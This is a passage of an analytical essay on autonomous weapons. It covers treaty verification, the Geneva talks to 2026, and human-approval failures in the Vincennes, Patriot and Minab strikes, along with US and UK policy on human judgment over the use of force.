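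Suppose the software raises one false alarm for every 10,000 hours that an aircraft spends near a rival's aircraft, and the two air forces together log 400 such hours a day. The software would then raise a false alarm every 25 days, and if it fired on every alarm, it would take a mistaken shot just as often. If people checked the alarms and rejected 99 in every 100, a mistaken shot would happen about once in seven years, but they would not reject that many if they had only five seconds to check each one.

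Unmanned aircraft can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unarmed American Global Hawk. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Having no crew aboard made restraint easier, but it mattered just as much that a person made the decision and had hours to think. The risk of escalation is therefore the strongest peace argument for treating autonomous weapons differently from remotely piloted ones, though it is largely untested because nobody has observed two autonomous fleets in a crisis.

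### How inspectors could check

A ban would be harder to verify than a limit on tanks, because inspectors cannot see whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire. Sparrow admitted that two aircraft with the same engines, sensors and weapons might have very different abilities because of their software. Engineers could develop that software in a simulator and install it later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, agreed that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take no more than a software switch. Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read their code, and could replace it after an inspection.

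A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. Altmann would have preferred such a ban, but by 2024 he considered it unrealistic because too many countries already had armed drones.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards what a weapon had done instead of trying to prove what it could do. Their method relies on a *hash function*, which turns a computer file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

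1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. The station computes a hash of this record. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command to fire. The state keeps the record itself.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the aircraft, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
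4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes from both boxes.
5. Months later, when the record no longer has military value, the organisation asks to see it and computes the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record, and the times show whether the command came before the shot.

The organisation could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as those in which a drone reacted faster than a person can or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. If a state carried out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them autonomous, and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

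Selecting a false record for inspection helps only if the inspectors can recognise that it is false. A matching hash proves that a record is unchanged since the attack, but not that it was accurate when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and a state could film an actor pressing buttons while software chose the targets. Altmann wanted researchers to study such forms of cheating systematically.

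A bigger problem is that the scheme would reveal a violation only after the attack. A state could obey the treaty through ten years of small wars, then activate a hidden autonomous mode on the first night of a large one, when its links fail and the advantage is greatest. Gubrud and Altmann replied that powerful autonomous weapons would need large trials that are hard to hide. Sparrow's remark about simulators counts against this. A simulator would probably be enough to prepare an attack on known types of radar, but relying on a swarm that had never flown in autonomous mode would be a serious risk for a commander.

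How much this matters depends on why states want the weapons. Imperfect checks may be enough to reassure a state that would give them up if its rival did too. But a state that wants them whatever its rival does, as in the scores above, will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it.

### The case against a ban

Two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman, made the best-known case against a ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they doubted that a ban would work and proposed that governments gradually develop codes of conduct from the existing law of war. They argued that even an effective ban would only exchange the risks of having the weapons for the risks of not having them. In *Armed Robots*, a New Republic article for a wider audience, they called it morally wrong not to seek whatever reductions automation might bring in the harm of war, and especially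 wrong to ban the research before anyone knew the benefits.

Supporters of a ban had conceded part of this. Altmann granted that if robots consistently outperformed people, one could argue that the law and ethics of war would require replacing the people, though he thought machines that capable would bring dangers far beyond war. Gubrud's comparison with the 500-pound bomb also favours the robot. But a ban on autonomous weapons release would still let a remote pilot use the recognition software, so civilians would lose protection mainly where no link to a person was possible and the only alternative was a cruder weapon. Gubrud gave the example of very small robots that cannot send back pictures clear enough for a person to judge.

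Opponents also warned that a ban would bind only the states that obeyed it. The history of landmines partly supports them. The United States, Russia and China all accepted a 1996 protocol that regulates landmines, but none joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving that treaty because of the threat from Russia. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the 1996 protocol to argue that the three major powers are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban.

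However, campaigners had sought the ban because they considered the protocol too weak, and an agreement among the major powers achieves little if it commits them only to what they already planned to do. The landmine comparison also has limits, because a treaty meant to prevent an arms race has to include the states taking part in it. A country can give up anti-personnel mines alone without losing a war, but according to Sparrow's argument it could not safely do the same with autonomous weapons.

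### From the first campaign to the talks of 2026

The campaign grew quickly once larger organisations joined it. ICRAC began working with Human Rights Watch in February 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Three days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and other groups, began in London in April 2013.

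States held their first talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. ICRAC had asked only for a discussion in 2009, and it announced that month that it had achieved this first aim (Sharkey 2014, *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*). By July it was demanding a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons in all circumstances (Sauer 2014, *ICRAC’s new mission statement*).

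The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding guidelines. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), most states at a meeting in autumn 2021 wanted a new binding agreement, while a minority considered existing law sufficient. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes how the demand shifted from banning a category of weapon to requiring that people keep meaningful control over the use of force, which avoids some of the argument over what counts as autonomous.

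In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and number of attacks. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

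The ban on targeting people resembles Canning's rule, and the remaining limits would permit many air defence weapons. These rules do little to prevent escalation. Two fleets of drones that fired on each other over an empty sea would be attacking military objects with no civilians nearby. The rule on supervision would help only if the exchange were slow enough for a person to stop it. ICRAC's founders had worried at least as much about such a clash as about harm to civilians, but the talks took place under a convention concerned with the injuries weapons cause.

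In November 2026 the convention's 128 members met in Geneva for a review conference and considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covered the weapons.

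Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account. The majority gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument". In the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" this instrument, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been weakened to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

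The conference adopted that version on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026), an international lawyer, gives a similarly modest assessment in the title of a blog post, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

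Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the convention. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions succeeded by negotiating there, where no single state could veto the result. States could negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way, probably without the United States and Russia. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons and restrain its members, but it would not bind those two countries, which are among the states most able to start the arms race that Altmann and Sparrow wanted to prevent.

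## Does a person in the loop control the attack?

Nearly everyone in the 2009 debate relied on human control. General Fraser assured reporters that airmen took part in every step, Canning wanted a person to approve any attack on people, and Altmann wanted the law to require a human decision for each weapons release. They all assumed that a person who has to approve an attack also decides whether it happens.

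Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, doubted that a person in the loop controls the attack. His *In the Loop?* (2009) argued that people had been moving out of the loop since long before anyone armed a robot. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight worked out when a bomber should drop its bombs. In the Gulf War of 1991, according to a B-52 navigator, the navigation computer opened the bomb bay doors and dropped the weapons.

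A ship's crew can override Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers, in any of its modes. Singer thought this power meant little once sailors believed the computer's judgments were faster and better than their own. In his view, they then had "only veto power" and were unwilling to use even that. If Singer is right, an operator who approves whatever the machine proposes does little more than delay the attack.

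Singer relied on two cases, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and the two jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. The official investigations support his argument much better in the Patriot case than in the Vincennes case.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. In Singer's account, Aegis displayed the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and none of the 18 people in the command crew would challenge the computer. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes almost the opposite. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which showed that Aegis held correct information about the airliner and the crew misreported it.

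| | What the ship reported afterwards | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,950 feet at launch, and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode II, 1100 | Mode III, 6760 |

A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. The crew knew that Iranian F-14s had been using Mode II code 1100.

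The mistake began with a sailor who supervised identification. He selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and queried its transponder. His device accepted replies only from a certain distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator typed that label onto the large display.

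A third sailor, now convinced that a fighter was approaching, began calling out that it was losing altitude, though his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested that the cause was scenario fulfilment, the error Arkin later hoped machines would avoid. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell.

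The crew could have checked the altitude and the code in seconds on almost any console. They could not see the aircraft, and it did not answer their radio warnings. On the military frequency they addressed an unidentified Iranian aircraft at first and a fighter later, and on the civilian emergency frequency they did not make clear which aircraft they were warning. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, a sailor also checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and its two airports were in different time zones.

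The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Two more details of Singer's account are wrong. One officer did object, jumping up and saying "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also told the regional commander that he intended to fire and asked whether the commander agreed, whereas Singer writes that the Navy's confidence in Aegis allowed the ship to fire without asking senior officers. The commander agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no independent data and relied on what the Vincennes told him, so adding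 him to the loop did not add a second check.

The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had made the errors, but the design had contributed. The captain's large display could not show altitude as it changed. Fogarty recommended adding this and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft automatically. The Pentagon's decisions to discipline nobody and to place the main blame on Iran deserve some caution, because it was judging its own people. The tapes are better evidence because they contradicted the Navy's own first account.

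Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, which gives Arkin some support. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the captain would have had to treat it the same way. A fully automatic ship with that rule in its software might have fired at the airliner too.

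On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the aircraft was a civilian flight. The captain judged that it was not a threat because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and earlier experience with such flights. He was not fighting anyone at the time, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system had misidentified the Tornado because its programmers had written very broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles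 available worldwide, and the aircraft's descent towards its airfield met them.

The battery queried the Tornado's transponder in an encrypted mode and got no answer. The transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

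Singer writes that the Patriot crews had only a few seconds. The Tornado case is more troubling because the crew had about a minute. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their drills covered general types of threat but not how to recognise false alarms.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had mistaken one of the two jets for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary omits how much time the crew that fired on the F-18 had and what checks they made.

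The board called Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic" and a poor match for the war. The procedure suited an attack by many missiles at once, but in 30 days Patriot crews fired at only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Patriot also attacked two friendly jets by mistake. That was one mistake per 20,500 flights, but the jets made up 18% of the eleven targets Patriot attacked, a share that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

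The crews were also out of practice at keeping track of all the aircraft around them. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed for this task "have atrophied".

American investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The fault therefore lay with the procedures rather than the crew. The machine misclassified the jet, and the Army had given the people who could have stopped the attack few ways to discover the error and little reason to look for one. The Defense Science Board wanted a new procedure with more human oversight and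 control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence *automation bias*. It leads people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though better information is available.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both with 80 students in a simulated flight. The students had to steer and respond to events that appeared on gauges, which were always right. Some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that announced events and recommended actions.

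When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it. The students had less training than a missile crew and much less at stake, so these percentages may not apply to war. But unlike the Patriot crew, they had the correct information in front of them.

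If a military operator behaved like these students, and recognition software made 10 wrong proposals in every 100, the operator would approve six or seven of the wrong ones. Requiring human approval would then prevent about a third of the wrongful attacks, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than the phrase "in the loop" implies.

Automation bias explains the Patriot case only in part, because the crew had also been ordered and trained to trust the machine. It explains the Vincennes case poorly, because the officers there trusted one another over a computer that had the right answer. A general warning against trusting machines would not have helped them.

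### Fifteen seconds for each decision

Even an operator with no such bias needs time. If one person supervises eight aircraft and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator must judge a proposal every 15 seconds on average. The Tornado's attackers had about a minute for a single decision.

Fifteen seconds is also only an average. If the proposals arrive at random, more than a quarter will come within five seconds of the one before. Switching between aircraft also worsens operators' performance. Singer cites research in which it fell by an average of 50% when they controlled two unmanned aircraft instead of one.

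If a proper check takes a minute, the operator can examine 60 of the 240 proposals that arrive in an hour. The aircraft do not attack the other 180 targets if every attack needs approval, but if the operator has only a veto, all 180 attacks go ahead unexamined. If one proposal in ten is wrong, about 18 of those unexamined attacks are wrongful, even if the operator catches every error among the 60.

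Requiring approval is therefore much safer in theory. But an operator who sees three-quarters of the targets escape will come under pressure to approve faster, and at 15 seconds each, the operator can approve all 240 attacks. An air force can avoid this by assigning four operators or by programming the aircraft to propose fewer targets. Either choice reduces the savings and speed that made the planners want autonomy.

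### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime. Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives more than 150 dead, including 123 children.

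Much of the rest comes from unnamed American officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the officials' account. The officials said the military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

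The same officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. These staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the underlying data and for identifying flaws in the intelligence. This does not contradict the officials' account. If both are true, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir says was never the software's function, and nobody did the check.

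David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The inquiry had not settled what part the software played, but he may well be right, since American commanders normally approve such targets. Even if a person did decide, it would still be unclear whether anyone had looked at a recent image of the site or had only confirmed an entry in a database.

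Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But by the officials' account, much of the failure came from problems that predated the software. An officer with a paper map and the same database could have approved the same target. The software may have made things worse by giving people a reason to assume that a person or a system had already checked the target.

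### When approval is real control

Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper for the talks in Geneva, that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target is not enough. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human action and accountability. The cases above suggest similar conditions for the person who approves an attack: enough time, independent information, an understanding of the machine and the freedom to refuse.

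The person needs enough time to make the check that the particular attack requires. A glance may be enough to confirm a warship in open sea, while a building in a town may take hours of watching. The person must also be allowed to use that time. The Patriot crew had a minute but had been trained not to wait.

The approver needs information that does not come from the recommendation. The crew of the Vincennes had such information on their consoles and did not look at it. At Minab, if the officials are right, the information was in a system that the people choosing targets were not using, so an extra hour with the main database would have changed nothing. Requiring someone to open an image taken in the last month before approving a building as a target would have taken a few minutes.

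Understanding the machine means knowing what its symbols stand for and how it tends to fail. The sailor on the Vincennes did not realise that his device was still querying the airport. A Patriot operator who knew how broad the criteria for a missile were would have had more reason to doubt the missile symbol. The staff at Central Command apparently misjudged what Maven would flag. They all needed a short, honest list of the system's known errors rather than the ability to read its code. Arkin's responsibility advisor did not provide such a list either.

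An operator's freedom to refuse depends partly on rank and orders. An operator who must justify every refusal but no approval will tend to approve. Freedom to refuse also depends on the consequences of refusing. If the Tornado had been a missile, holding fire could have killed the Patriot crew, and Captain Rogers believed that his ship faced the same danger. A Reaper pilot who holds fire usually loses a target but faces no personal risk, although troops on the ground may be in danger. Human approval can therefore be more genuine for a remotely piloted aircraft than for the defensive weapons in Singer's two examples, provided that the pilot is not also supervising seven other aircraft.

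Armed forces can test whether the conditions hold. After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty suggested that some of the target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. An air force could test recognition software in a similar way, by planting false targets among the real ones and counting how many its operators reject. Their approval is a meaningful check if they reject 19 out of 20, but if they approve 13 out of 20, as the students did with the faulty aid, most of the software's mistakes will go through with human approval.

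## Would the requirement for human approval last?

Human approval protects civilians only while armed forces insist on it. American officials in the 2000s gave assurances that their forces would. Sparrow predicted that armed forces would eventually stop insisting on it, for the same reasons they wanted unmanned aircraft.

### The assurance and the prediction

*Killer robots* contains the most explicit assurance. In April 2002 Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan to replace its main battle tank with a network of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft. The manager, an Army colonel, was "very quick to insist" that a human operator would consider and approve any decision to open fire. General Fraser's statement in 2009 that airmen took part in every step was weaker because it covered only existing aircraft.

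Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the problem of responsibility "in the short-to-medium term". But he saw a tension in building machines to act by themselves and then forbidding them to do so. He expected the speed of battle and attacks on communication links to make approval a handicap, and once one country did without it, others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

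Neither claim is easy to check as it stands. The colonel spoke for one programme, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009 before most of its robots were built. If his assurance had covered all weapons, it would have been false from the start, because Phalanx and Patriot could already fire automatically. A testable version would be that no American or British unmanned aircraft will release a weapon unless a person has approved that particular attack.

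Sparrow predicted that governments would adopt rules allowing aircraft to attack without human approval of each attack, and that air forces would then use them that way because of speed, jamming or competition. He set no deadline, so a lack of such attacks by 2026 cannot refute his prediction. Governments may also permit such attacks years before any air force carries one out.

### Britain's changing words

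In 2009, Royal Air Force crews in Nevada flew armed Reapers over Afghanistan and decided when to fire. British rules of engagement required human involvement during a mission, according to QinetiQ's Nigel Mills, but a government can change such rules without passing a law.

The Ministry of Defence was more guarded than Mills in its 2011 doctrine note, which reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with human-like understanding. The ministry wrote that it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. But it also described an aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step away, and considered such an attack legal if the software could apply the law of war and the rules of engagement correctly. It added that the human role, previously a legal requirement, was being eroded.

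The policy described what the ministry intended at the time, and the note gave no legal reason why that could not change. In 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. By 2022 the ministry's wording was "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Having a person approve each attack would meet this standard, but in some settings it might be enough for a person to decide only where and when to switch the weapon on.

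The change does not prove that Britain has given up individual approval, and the later wording also covers ships' guns, for which approving every shot was never practical. Even so, the 2011 statement offered less assurance after 2022.

### The American directive

The United States put its policy in writing in November 2012, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it and later annotated the revised text (Scharre 2023). The directive applies to guided munitions as well as aircraft, ships and vehicles. It excludes mines, so a new version of CAPTOR, the submarine-hunting mine that Canning cited, would probably fall outside it.

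The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human help. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a person in the loop and includes fire-and-forget missiles among them. The classification depends on whether the weapon or the operator picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is, so a simple mine-like drone can be autonomous and a very sophisticated missile semi-autonomous.

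Both kinds must be designed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people have read this phrase as a promise of human approval. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. It notes that even the specialist press has made this mistake. When General John Murray insisted on having a human in the decision, Breaking Defense reported that this was official policy.

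The reason lies in the words "appropriate" and "judgment". A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon. "Judgment" covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not have to mean manual control.

Suppose a commander sends ten unmanned aircraft to destroy missile launchers in a desert area of 20 by 20 kilometres between midnight and two in the morning. The commander has studied the area, knows how the software performed in tests there, and has set the time and the boundaries. The aircraft find and destroy seven launchers. Nobody approved the seven attacks individually, but the commander exercised judgment over the use of force. If senior officials had accepted that level of judgment as appropriate for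 this weapon and this use, the mission would comply with the directive.

A commander who spends a day studying a desert before sending a weapon there may protect civilians better than an operator who has 15 seconds to approve an attack on each launcher. But the commander's advance judgment is a different safeguard from the one the Army colonel described to Sparrow, and it works badly where the situation changes after the weapon has left.

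### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Several types of weapon are exempt.

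| Type of weapon in the 2023 text | Who selects each target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | An operator, who may select a specific group | No |
| Supervised defence of bases, crewed platforms or deployed unmanned vehicles against sudden or mass attacks | Software, and only objects as targets | No |
| Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers | Software | No |
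| Other autonomous weapons | Software | Yes, twice |

The exemption for defence puts part of Canning's idea into policy, because it allows software to attack objects but not to select people. It also covers missile and drone attacks, where the argument from speed is strongest. But if a piloted fighter counts as an object, the exemption has the same problem as Canning's rule, since destroying the fighter may kill the pilot.

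The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In the 2012 version, the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. Urgent need is most likely in wartime, which is also when Sparrow expected the most pressure to drop human approval.

One rule in the 2012 directive addressed a problem that the Flight Plan had left open. It required a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned platform to be designed so that, if it lost its link, it could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. An aircraft could therefore bomb a bunker chosen before take-off, but not a missile battery it came across after the link failed. Because the rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, an air force that wanted its aircraft to attack the battery could classify the aircraft as autonomous and ask for the senior review.

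For ten years, nobody completed that review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or officials had waived it. The first explanation would suggest that the services were in less of a hurry than Sparrow expected, while the second would support him.

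ICRAC's Mark Gubrud read the 2012 directive as permission from the beginning. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012), he called it at first glance a "stony rejection" of the campaign for a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons under certain guidelines. Gubrud was right that the directive contains no ban. But the Pentagon had no special review for these weapons before 2012, so describing the directive only as a loosening would be misleading.

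### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the January 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023), that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Pentagon's news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the directive's core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment.

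The new text added a working group to advise on reviews and a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs one. It also included the department's principles for artificial intelligence, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This helps prevent software tested in a desert from being used in a city without another review.

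Two smaller changes have had less attention. In 2012 testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against an adapting enemy, whereas in 2023 it had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how software will behave in war, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The exemption for supervised defence, which in 2012 covered bases and platforms with people in them, had also expanded by 2023 to cover deployed vehicles with nobody aboard. An unmanned aircraft could therefore qualify if it shot at incoming missiles while an operator supervised.

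The gap in review extends beyond the aircraft, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab, may therefore be exempt from the senior review even when people approve nearly everything it proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system and update its definition of an autonomous weapon to match.

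Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but found it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. This conclusion was predictable, since the organization was campaigning for a treaty. The Pentagon and its critics do agree about what the directive's text allows on human approval.

### The order to revise it again

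On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. According to CSIS, the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision before. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of artificial intelligence.

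The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action, and it keeps commanders accountable. It does not order the Pentagon to remove people from decisions to attack, but its conditions fit a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene, at least as well as a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack.

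In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would compress testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He warned that enemies might deliberately provoke such accidents so that allies would close their bases to American forces. Losing the use of an airfield could offset much of the advantage of a drone's speed, which is a military argument for slower adoption that Sparrow did not consider.

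Other pressure pushed toward the outcome Sparrow expected. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers of artificial intelligence to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted the option of using the models in such weapons, whether or not it had a particular one in mind.

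Congress pushed back to some extent. Laws already required the Pentagon to report any waiver, to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to list each year until 2029 the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A Senate bill would go further by writing parts of the directive into law. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill did not detail what human judgment would look like, so even if it passed, that central phrase could stay as flexible as before.

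Rules also matter less if programmes ignore them. In October 2026 the GAO reported on AI projects that included target recognition and weapons for use against camouflage. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted such projects did not always closely follow the Defense Department's guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not show that anyone skipped a weapons review.

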